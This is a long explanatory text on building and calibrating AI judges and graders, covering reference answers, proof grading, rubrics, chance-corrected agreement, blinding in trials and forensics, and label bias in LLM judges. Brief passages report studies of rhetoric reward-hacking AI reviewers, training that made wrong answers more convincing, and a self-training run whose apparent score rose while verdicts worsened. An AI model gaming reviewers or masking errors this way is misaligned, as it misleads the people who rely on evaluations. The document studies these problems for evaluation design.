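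False alarms tend to come from paraphrase, from claims that combine several passages, and from common knowledge that the source doesn't state. Paraphrase is a particular problem for smaller tools. Kumar and colleagues also tested an entailment model, which checks only whether one statement follows from another. On answers close to their sources, it found slightly more errors than the language-model judge and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, barely above chance. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the language-model judge to include a citation with every error it reported cut its false alarms by about a seventh.

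### Deriving the answer again

When there is no test, answer key or source to check against, an evaluator can solve the task itself. It should do this before it sees the output, because an evaluator that first reads "ten pens qualify for the discount" may accept that step and check only the arithmetic. The procedure is to give the evaluator only the task, record its answer, and then compare that answer with the one in the output. If they differ, at least one is wrong, and a third check has to determine which.

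An early version for language models is Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2023. The model drafts a response, writes questions to check the facts in it, answers those questions and revises the draft. In the "factored" form, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft. For the pens answer, one question might be "Does an order of exactly ten count as more than ten?" The model's earlier mistake isn't in that prompt, but the model may still repeat it.

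Suppose an evaluator compares outputs with its own answers, solves 70% of the questions correctly, and makes mistakes unrelated to those of the system under evaluation. It will wrongly flag about 30% of correct outputs because its own answers to those questions are wrong. It will pass a wrong output only when it happens to reach the same wrong answer, which should be rare. But if both systems misread "more than ten" in the same way, both will answer £24 and the evaluator will record a match.

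More recent training methods have a model solve each problem many times and treat its most common answer as the key. They rely on the model's wrong answers differing from one another. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of these keys were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the resulting verdicts were correct because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong key. Verdicts can become less accurate as training continues. In another run, the share of correct verdicts fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the model's apparent score kept rising. An outside check can help a great deal. When researchers required a formal proof of the most common answer, models trained about as well as they did with the true answers.

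Using a different model for the second derivation reduces the risk of shared mistakes, but different models still often make the same ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of models that check whether bibliography entries are genuine, compares two models' verdicts on 1,119 entries. The models agreed on 894 entries, and both were wrong on 274 (31%) of those. In most of these shared errors, the models flagged a genuine entry as fake. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges together provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

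### Judges that can't answer the question themselves

In many evaluations, a judge sees only a question and a response and must decide whether the response is correct. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such a judge's verdicts depend on whether it could have answered the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour writing and checking each one. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts gave each of the 1,200 responses three labels. The researchers excluded the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

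Five of the six models then served as judges. In one version of the test, each judge saw a correct and an incorrect response and had to choose the correct one. The judge had either no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or an expert's. The table shows agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's reference |
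|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference, these judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. An expert's reference restored most of the lost agreement on the other questions. The "own answer" column shows the effect of re-derivation, which improved agreement on questions the judge could answer but made no difference or reduced agreement on the rest.

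Judging one response at a time was harder. Without a reference, GPT-4o reached a kappa of only 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the rest. The expert's reference raised these to 0.59 and 0.81. So even a model that answers a question correctly can be mediocre at verifying responses to it without a reference.

A reference has to be correct to help. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average agreement across the five judges was 0.69 with an expert's reference and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had confirmed as correct. It fell to 0.46 with no reference, and to 0.21 with one that the researchers had altered to be wrong. Agreement was 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, so a subtly wrong reference did much more harm than an irrelevant one. Wrong references are a realistic danger, since 15 of the 40 that came with the MT-Bench questions,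 all written by GPT-4, had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a model may write the reference as long as a person verifies it.

There are two reasons for caution about these figures. The experts had the same references when they labelled the responses, which probably raised their agreement with judges that were also given references. The judges are also old models, and current ones could answer many more of these questions. Current judges would still have the same problem with harder questions, which developers choose when they test a leading model. Gupta and Joshi cite a more direct sign of the difficulty. One verifier without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of its problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. As the models that wrote the responses became stronger, the share of wrong responses the verifier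 caught fell from 68% to 17%.

### Grading mathematical proofs

A proof often has no final answer to compare, and a reference proof shows only one valid method. The human graders for *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, therefore judged whether the argument was sound and gave full credit for methods that the reference didn't use. A judge must likewise use the reference to see what needs proving, and then check the steps of the proof it is grading.

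In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested how well AI judges grade proofs for Olympiad problems. The judges saw the problem, a reference solution and the proof, and were assessed on how often they agreed with human graders about whether the proof passed, defined as at least 6 marks out of 7. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the humans on 87.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5%, a difference too small to rank them. Failing every proof would have produced 71.5% agreement. Judging the whole sample cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7.

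Grayzel then had three inexpensive judges grade the benchmark's full 1,000 proofs and compared ways of combining their verdicts. Converted into misses and false alarms, with the human pass mark taken as the truth, the results are:

| A proof passes if | Faulty proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three judges pass it | 45 of 659 | 76 of 341 | 0.85 |
| At least two judges pass it | 107 of 659 | 30 of 341 | 0.87 |

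The stricter rule more than doubles the false alarms but cuts the misses by more than half. Even so, the humans failed about one in seven of the proofs it passes. That error rate may be tolerable in a benchmark average, but it means that a pass is not enough evidence to announce a new theorem.

The reference solution's contribution is less clear, because Grayzel didn't run the same judges without it. He points to a separate study in which cheap judges without a reference trailed the leading models by about 10% in accuracy, and suggests that a reference leaves the judge with less to work out.

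Assigning an exact mark is harder than deciding pass or fail. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 US Olympiad, matching each error to a deduction in the marking scheme. Two human experts gave the resulting 48 solutions exactly the same mark 58% of the time, and were within one mark of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human marks as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The set is small, but the human figures are a useful limit on what to expect from a judge, because the correct mark is only as well defined as the experts' agreement on it.

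Proof graders also raise false alarms over omitted steps. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of students' solutions 86.67% of the time, while a language model agreed with the graduate assistants 67.33% of the time. The model often found real mistakes but penalized them more heavily than the assistants did, and it marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to omit. The assistants knew this convention from the course, so a designer who wants a model to follow it should include it in the grading instructions.

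## Scoring quality against a standard

The course's rule about which steps a student may skip is a small part of a standard. A quality grader can apply only the standard it is given. To build one, a designer chooses the standard, splits it into criteria, picks the form of the verdict, describes each score level, compares the grader's scores with human scores, and reports their agreement, corrected for chance.

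The standard should come from people who know what the output is for. To build a judge of peer reviews, *AppliedScientist* (2026) showed human annotators a set of reviews and asked them to describe what separated the good from the poor. Asking a language model for the criteria is quicker, but the model may then score outputs consistently on qualities that nobody needs.

### Making one criterion usable

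Suppose a shop wants to grade an assistant that quotes prices, and its first criterion is "explains the price well". Two graders could reasonably disagree about the answer "Ten pens at £3 each, so £30." One likes its brevity, the other objects that it doesn't mention the discount, and the criterion gives no way to decide between them.

The designer has to decide what the explanation is for. If customers should be able to check the price themselves, they need to see the arithmetic and to know whether a discount applies. These are separate conditions, so the designer can write two yes/no items or define a scale with a description, called an anchor, for each level:

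- 0: gives a total and nothing else.
- 1: shows the arithmetic or states whether the discount applies, but not both.
- 2: shows the arithmetic and states whether the discount applies.

The short answer scores 1. Trying the draft on a dozen real answers will reveal cases the anchors don't cover, such as whether "at our usual price" counts as stating that no discount applies. The designer decides each case and adds the decision to the criterion. A final instruction might read: "Accept any wording. Ignore tone and whether the price is right, because other criteria cover those."

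The wrong answer of £24 scores 2 under this criterion because it states that the discount applies and shows the sums. The rubric therefore still needs a separate line for the correct total.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined the mistakes leading models made when checking single rubric criteria. Sometimes the models counted a criterion as fully met on partial evidence. Other times they added requirements that the criterion didn't contain, such as a particular phrase. Peng and colleagues also removed criteria that called for a personal preference, depended on missing information or combined several independent conditions. For example, nobody can check "uses the most up-to-date information" unless the criterion specifies a source or a date. About 6% of the criteria they had collected from published benchmarks were too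 ambiguous or impossible to verify.

### Yes/no items, scales and comparisons

People can label yes/no items more consistently than scales. Peng and colleagues chose yes/no items for that reason, noting that a graded scale needs its own design and far more subjective calibration. But on a yes/no item, an answer that barely meets the criterion gets the same mark as an excellent one.

A scale records differences in quality, but its scores can shift with the prompt. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compares AI ratings of 120 conference papers with the official human reviewers' scores, which averaged 4.8. One Gemini 3.5 model gave an average of 7.7 under a standard prompt and 6.5 under a strict one. The strict prompt brought the model's scores closer to the human average, but the model was still about as poor at telling which papers the humans preferred. Its rank correlation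 with the human scores was 0.45 under the standard prompt and 0.46 under the strict one.

In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator decides which of two outputs is better. This needs no anchors and suits a developer choosing between two versions of a system, but it doesn't show whether either version is good enough to release. A win rate also doesn't show how much better the winner is, because a system that wins every comparison may be slightly better or far better each time. Earlier studies that Peng and colleagues cite found that a judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the outputs, so it is sensible to run each pair in both orders.

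### Agreement beyond chance

To calibrate a judge, at least two people independently score a sample of outputs and then settle their disagreements. The judge scores the same sample. If the people often disagree, the criterion needs rewriting before anyone tests the judge on it.

Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose 90% of outputs satisfy a criterion. Two graders who each pass a random 90% will agree on 82% of them, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

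κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the graders agree on 85% of these outputs, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, which is poor.

Correcting for chance agreement also makes results from different sets easier to compare. Two groups of annotators agreed on 90.4% of Peng and colleagues' labels, with a kappa of 0.81. *AppliedScientist* reports 92% agreement for its judge of peer reviews, also with a kappa of 0.81. The kappas match despite the different raw figures because chance agreement, calculated backwards from the formula, was about 50% in the first set and 58% in the second.

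For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa is usually the better choice because it penalises large disagreements more heavily. Correlation can't replace it, because a judge that scored every output exactly three points higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them.

### How reliably judges check single criteria

RuVerBench, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, tests whether a judge can tell if an output meets a single rubric criterion. It has 1,615 items from deep research, where the output is a long report, and 843 from agentic coding, where the output is the full record of an AI system's work on a software project. Each item pairs an output with one yes/no criterion and a human label. The labelling took about 500 hours of skilled work.

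In one item that a judge scored incorrectly, a coding assistant had a hidden instruction never to reveal secrets from a certain file and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key from the file, the assistant refused and explained that a strict rule against exposing secrets prevented it. The criterion was whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered yes because the assistant had kept the key secret, but the correct answer was no because the refusal disclosed the rule.

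Peng and colleagues tested 18 models. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over the categories of criteria in each field.

| Evaluator | Deep research | Agentic coding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.947 | 0.865 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.922 | 0.843 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.917 | 0.850 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.914 | 0.894 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.856 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.516 | 0.617 |
| Human annotators, average | 0.945 | 0.905 |

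The best judge in each field did about as well as the human annotators. The comparison probably favours the humans slightly, because the final labels came from settling disagreements between the two sets of human labels, so any error that both groups made counts as correct. All these scores are higher than a designer should expect from an ordinary rubric, because Peng and colleagues had already removed the ambiguous criteria. The models predate the summer of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

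Coding was harder for nearly every model, and length is one likely reason. The coding records average 49,400 tokens (word fragments), and the reports 7,100. The evidence for one criterion may also be spread across several places. An overall score can hide a serious weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 0.830 on coding overall but only 0.721 on criteria about tool use.

Checking several criteria in one call saves money. On deep research tasks, batching had small, mixed effects on accuracy. On coding tasks, every model Peng and colleagues tested got worse once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than 0.10. Evaluation designers grading long outputs should therefore check one criterion per call where the budget allows.

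Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same judge helped in both fields, and more in coding. Most of the gain came within three to five votes. Further votes added little because voting cancels random variation but doesn't correct a judge that consistently misreads a criterion.

Voting across different models might remove more errors. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On average, two models' errors overlapped by 16% in deep research and 21% in coding. If overlap means the share of the pair's combined errors that both models made, independent errors would overlap by roughly 4% and 7% at the models' error rates. The models' mistakes are therefore fairly different but far from independent.

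### Do detailed criteria help?

Writing anchors and rulings takes time, and some evidence suggests that it sometimes achieves little. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss and colleagues (2025) gave several judges, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, increasingly detailed instructions about the quality they were scoring. The most detailed instructions brought the scores only slightly closer to human ones. For some aspects of textual quality, a simple measure of how predictable the text was to a language model matched human scores better than the judges' scores did.

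These were common qualities, such as coherence, and a model has seen many examples of them in training. Detail should matter more when the standard is specific to one setting, such as a course's rules about which steps students may omit.

RuVerBench offers only a partial check on newer models, because Peng and colleagues varied the strictness of the prompt but not the amount of detail. They compared a default prompt with one that accepted equivalent wording and one that required the criterion to be met explicitly and completely. In deep research, no model's score moved by more than 0.04. In coding, the strict prompt raised the scores of Qwen3.5-27B by 0.118 and GPT-OSS-120B by 0.085 but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 0.092. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, but Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six models in this test. Some of the movement may be noise,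 because there were only about 170 coding items. A designer can't assume that a prompt that improves one judge will improve another, and has to test each change against human labels.

### Why a quality score is weak evidence of correctness

Even if a judge agrees closely with people about quality, its scores may be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. The scores are somewhat informative in a batch of mixed quality, because careless work is often both badly written and wrong, but much less so when all the outputs are fluent.

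*JudgeBench* (Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested judges in that situation. Each item paired a correct and an incorrect response to a difficult question, both written by the same model, so style offered little help. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, did only slightly better than guessing. In September 2025, Nvidia's *RLBFF* reported that a reward model scored 81.4% on the same test, and newer judges have probably passed that. Scores have plausibly risen because stronger judges can work out more of the answers themselves, which is verification and wouldn't make an impression of quality any better as evidence.

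A good explanation might be expected to expose a wrong answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested this by asking raters whether an answer was correct, with and without the justification that the model had given for it. The raters saw the question in both conditions. To measure how much the justifications helped, Zhu and colleagues sorted the responses into four groups and averaged the raters' accuracy with the justification across them:

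v = ¼ (W₀ + W₁ + R₀ + R₁)

W stands for wrong answers and R for right ones. The subscript is 1 if the verdict without the justification was correct and 0 if it wasn't. As with balanced accuracy, a rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, which is chance.

In a small study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without the justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference was about four judgements out of 152 in each condition, which is too small to show that justifications do harm, but there is no sign that they helped. Three language-model raters improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with the justifications. They started low partly because Zhu and colleagues had chosen the problems so that quick model verdicts without the justification were wrong on half of them.

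The results on training are more directly relevant to quality scores. Zhu and colleagues studied a small open model, Tulu 3.1 8B, before and after preference optimisation, a training stage that rewards responses people or other models prefer. They looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that raters had accepted without seeing a justification. When shown the justification, raters caught 71.7% of these errors before this stage and 60.2% after it. The researchers suggest that the training made the text around wrong answers more fluent and removed cues that had revealed the errors.

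Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have less helpful justifications, mainly on their wrong answers. This may be partly because strong models fail mostly on hard questions, where errors are harder to spot. Sorting by the verdict without the justification controls for some of that difficulty, but perhaps not all. Rewriting justifications in a different style didn't help raters. The two methods that did help added new information, one from the model's other attempts at a mathematics problem and the other from an external fact-check.

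### When there is no single correct answer

A condolence letter, a lesson plan or a summary has no answer key, so an evaluator can only score it against a standard. Comparing such work with a single reference can make grading less accurate, as when Kumar and colleagues' judge rejected accurate news summaries because they differed from the human-written one. The sensible test of a quality score for such work is whether it agrees with the people whose judgement matters.

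The reply is right about the output as a whole but doesn't cover every statement in it. A lesson plan can be excellent overall and still give the wrong boiling point for ethanol, so someone has to check such statements separately.

### Peer reviews judged without the papers

Peer reviews are a good example, because a paper has no single correct review, but each criticism in a review can be right or wrong. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The papers had gone through rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics for detailed comments on drafts. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews, and GPT-5.5 was the judge.

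GPT-5.5 rated the AI review better overall in every pair, according to Times Higher Education. Three former journal editors ranked ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. If each editor ranked all ten, that is 26 of 30 judgements, a clear preference, but the sample is very small.

The judge made its overall ranking "from the reviews alone", as King and Worthington put it. It had a list of topics relevant to the paper, such as methods or figures, which the researchers had an AI model draw up from the manuscript beforehand, but not the manuscript itself. In this ranking, the judge could therefore reward a criticism for being specific and constructive but couldn't check it against the manuscript. For example, advice to control for household income is useful unless the paper already does so in its second table, and a judge without the paper can't tell whether it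 does.

Musgrave argues in *The Machine Starts* that the judges in King and Worthington's study, who did not have the papers, could compare only the form of the reviews and not their scholarship. This is a fair criticism of the overall ranking, but it leaves out other parts of the study. King and Worthington separately checked each review's claims against the manuscript, and they report that the AI reviews had no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviews' rate. Musgrave also writes that the study has no test to separate form from substance, but King and Worthington did test for a preference for AI prose by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style.

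The ranking is therefore good evidence that the AI reviews looked better on the chosen criteria, and the check against the manuscripts is the evidence that their claims were more often true. Neither shows that the criticisms were important or that the reviews found the papers' worst faults. A review could make 20 accurate remarks about labels and captions and still miss a fatal flaw in the design. King and Worthington acknowledge that they didn't measure how much the papers improved after revision.

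The choice of criteria is a further weakness. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays the complaint that a language model generated the dimensions for comparing reviews and that nobody checked them against human-written ones. Times Higher Education reports that the editors and the AI judge used the same rapidPeer criteria. If so, their agreement suggests that they applied the criteria correctly but can't show that the criteria were the right ones. Erz also reports that critics suspect the editors weren't specialists in the papers' fields, which would have made mistaken criticisms harder for them to notice.

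In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviews were detailed but often generic, too positive in their recommendations and uneven in their use of evidence from the paper under review. They warn that an aggregate score can overstate a review's quality, and King and Worthington cite this warning as their reason for checking claims.

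In another design, specialists assess the criticisms one by one. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists did this for reviews of papers from Nature-family journals and also compared whole reviews. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human review on 48.6% of papers, and at least as good as the lowest-rated one on 73.4%. The AI and human reviews were rated much closer together than in King and Worthington's study. But the two studies used different AI models, papers and human reviewers, so the difference in results can't be attributed to what the judges saw.

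Researchers can test whether reviewers catch serious faults by planting known errors in a paper and counting how many each reviewer reports, which turns the question into one of verification. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish press report, describes an experiment in which 15 language models received the material from a 2008 study of 607 human reviewers. The reviewers had found 27% of the errors planted in three papers on clinical trials. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and even the weakest model found more than half. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers, who were not told to list every error and may have stopped at the first one that justified rejection. Counting planted errors measures only what reviewers miss, so the design also needs a count of false criticisms.

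## Choosing what to hide: authorship, reasoning and other people's verdicts

King and Worthington's judge didn't see the manuscripts, so it couldn't check the criticisms it ranked. If each review had been labeled with its author's name, the judge might have reacted to the name as well as to the review. A designer therefore has to decide separately whether the evaluator should see each item.

### Two ways to spoil a score

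Samuel Messick, an American psychologist who studied educational tests, described both problems. In testing, a "construct" is the quality a test should measure. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something else, as when long, wordy questions on a mathematics test lower the marks of pupils who read slowly. Construct under-representation means that the test leaves out part of the construct, as a mathematics test would if it covered only addition.

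An evaluator can receive too much information or too little. Suppose it must decide whether £24 is the right price for ten pens. If it becomes more lenient after learning that a well-known model wrote the answer, its verdict partly measures the model's reputation. If it never sees the condition "more than ten", it can't check whether the answer is consistent with that condition.

To decide whether to hide an item, a designer can ask whether someone defending a verdict could properly cite it as a reason. "The price is wrong because the discount starts at eleven pens" is a proper reason, so the discount condition bears on the verdict. "The price is right because a good model wrote it" isn't a reason about this price. Showing the model's name adds no proper reason for any verdict, but it can still change verdicts. The rule is therefore to show what bears on the verdict and hide anything else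 that could sway it.

Whether a piece of information helps or misleads an evaluator depends on the question. The date of a poem has no bearing on whether the poem is good, but the date of a list of government ministers matters a great deal when judging whether the list is current. Some information can both help and mislead. An author's working can help an evaluator find a bad step, but it can also lead the evaluator to accept a wrong answer.

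### Blinded assessors in medical trials

Medical researchers have measured how unnecessary information affects evaluators' judgements. In a typical trial, some patients receive a new treatment, others don't, and an assessor judges each patient's outcome, such as whether a wound has healed. Knowing who received the treatment doesn't help with that judgement, but an assessor who hopes the treatment works may be slightly quicker to decide that a treated patient's wound has healed.

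Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, with 4,391 patients in all. For each trial they calculated the odds ratio, which is the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. A value below 1 favours the treatment. They then compared the two sets of assessors:

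ratio of odds ratios = OR(unblinded) / OR(blinded)

On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). At that average, if blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, a modest benefit, unblinded assessors would find 0.51, which would make the treatment look very good.

Reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded results. The assessors disagreed about far more patients (a median of 22%, in the 12 trials with data), but most of the disagreements cancelled out, and the rest favoured the treatment. Unblinded assessors counted 35% fewer failures than blinded ones in the treated groups and 18% fewer in the control groups. Someone who checks only an evaluator's overall agreement with another could easily miss a bias like this, so it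 is worth calculating agreement separately for each system under comparison.

Later work by the same group also found that unblinded assessors exaggerated effects. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013) reports an exaggeration of 68% for outcomes scored on a scale, though the confidence interval runs from 14% to 230%. Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 66 trials and found an average exaggeration of about 29%.

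A larger project, MetaBLIND, found no such effect. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared blinded with unblinded trials on the same medical question. On average, the estimated benefits did not differ, whether patients, carers or assessors were blinded. Moustgaard and colleagues say blinding may matter less than most researchers believe, but that imprecision or confounding could also explain the result. They still recommend blinding as a safeguard.

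Confounding is a serious possibility because MetaBLIND compared different trials. A team that blinds its assessors may also recruit more patients and follow them up more carefully, and either difference could hide or imitate an effect of blinding. Hróbjartsson argues that comparing two assessors of the same patients is more reliable, because the patients, treatment and trial are then the same. The type of outcome may also matter. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 review, reports an average ratio of 1.01 from studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, and exaggerated effects from studies of subjective outcomes alone. But its figure for subjective yes/no outcomes is the 0.64 from Hróbjartsson and colleagues, so it isn't independent support.

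In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) expressed moderate confidence in the within-trial finding that unblinded assessors overestimate benefits, and low confidence in the wider pooled evidence. That seems about right. The within-trial studies give good reason to blind an assessor who has to exercise judgement, but they don't establish how large the bias will be in a new trial. In six of the 21 trials of 2012, the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones.

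### Task-relevant information in forensic science

Forensic scientists know one objection to this rule well. Most people who confess are guilty, so a fingerprint examiner who knows that a suspect has confessed will probably be right more often. Hiding the confession therefore needs a justification.

The reason is that the court will hear about the confession anyway. If the confession has also influenced the fingerprint examiner, the court counts it twice, once as a confession and once as a fingerprint match. A false confession would then seem to have independent support.

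The same reply applies to the reputations of AI models. Strong models are right more often, so an evaluator could avoid some mistakes by trusting them. But people usually run an evaluation to find out how good a model is, and a score based partly on the model's reputation is poor evidence of that.

In 2015 the US National Commission on Forensic Science, a federal advisory body, recommended that examiners rely only on task-relevant information, meaning what they need to draw a conclusion from the physical evidence by correctly applying an accepted method. The surface a fingerprint came from can be task-relevant, since a curved surface distorts the print. A confession is task-irrelevant, even if it is strong evidence of guilt.

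Another examiner's conclusion is also task-irrelevant. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Colleagues confirmed the match, but they knew the first examiner's conclusion. In blind verification, the second examiner compares the prints without knowing that conclusion.

Laboratories can accidentally reveal the first examiner's conclusion to the second. If they send only matches for verification, the second examiner can guess the first verdict just from receiving the case, so laboratories also need to send cases where the first examiner found no match. A prompt that begins "Double-check this flagged answer" gives a second AI judge the same kind of hint.

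Some information is necessary for a judgment but can also bias it. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print to make the comparison, but may then find matching details in a smudged print from the crime scene. One solution is for the examiner to record the details of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. An AI judge can likewise record a verdict on the price of the pens before it reads the author's working, so that the designer can see how the working changed the verdict.

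### Author labels

The within-trial design is easy to use with AI judges. Researchers have a judge score the same output twice, with one label changed the second time, and compare the scores.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges favour their own work. This is hard to measure with ordinary text, because a judge might prefer its own writing for its style or because the writing is better. The researchers therefore had ten models select story ingredients instead of writing. Each model chose 20 items from a pool of 200 one-sentence ingredients, such as an event or a character, and did this 30 times. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

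Without labels, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same marks.

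They then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, one its own and one from another model, and showed each with a true label and with a false one. The labels named no model. The average ratings were:

| Who made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The true author made almost no difference to the rating, but the label did. Compared with unlabelled ratings, "another language model" lowered scores by an average of 0.28 points across the ten judges and "your own selection" raised them by 0.15, a gap of 0.43 points between the two labels. The effect varied by judge. Claude Opus 4.7 raised scores only for work labelled as its own, whereas GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

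In a follow-up with written research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. The effect therefore isn't limited to lists of story ingredients, though it was smaller and less uniform for proposals. Chae and colleagues didn't test tasks with a verifiable answer, where a label may have less effect. Their result matters most for systems in which a model revises its own drafts, since the prompt often tells the model that it wrote the draft.

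Labels that describe the author can have larger effects. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and asked which text in each pair was better. Humans wrote all the texts, but the labels were invented. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when it was labelled "human" and the second "language model", and 61% of the time when the labels were swapped. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 62% of the time when it was labelled "expert" and the second "unknown source", and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped.

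Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank experts above other humans, humans above language models, and language models above unknown sources. The evidence for the lower part of this ranking includes several comparisons where the difference is only three to seven verdicts out of 100, although the differences are all in the same direction.

Dates had the largest effect. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% of the time with the dates reversed. For some factual questions, the year is a proper reason for doubt because an answer from 1950 may be out of date, so Marioriyad and colleagues are a little harsh in treating the effect as pure bias. That reason doesn't apply to short stories, where GPT-4o's preference for the new label was still 16 points.

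The judges' written justifications cited clarity, completeness and similar qualities, and none mentioned a label. A judge's explanations therefore don't reliably show whether a label influenced it, and removing the label is safer than telling the judge to ignore it and then looking for signs that it did.

### When the work gives the author away

Removing a name does not blind an evaluator who can recognise the author from the work. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had to exclude trials in which assessors could similarly recognise the treatment. In one, the X-rays showed a ceramic material that only the treated patients had.

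AI models also leave traces that can identify them. In the story experiment, a simple program guessed which model had made each selection by comparing it with the five most similar ones. It was right 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, even though the models had contributed no words of their own. Ordinary prose contains many more clues. A signature, a file name or a sentence in which the model introduces itself can also reveal the author.

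Even if a program can identify an author, a judge may not do the same, or may not let it affect the verdict. After Chae and colleagues made their adjustments, the judges showed no preference, on average, for their own unlabelled selections. The researchers suggest that the traces were too faint for the judges to notice. The risk of such a preference is greater with full text, and they cite earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues in which models that were better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more.

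Rewriting every output in one style can help, and Chae and colleagues had a separate model do this to the research proposals. But rewriting can introduce or remove errors, and it can't be used when the standard includes clarity or style, because it would erase the differences that the judge has to score. In that case, a designer can at least avoid using a judge that also wrote some of the candidates.

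### Other people's answers

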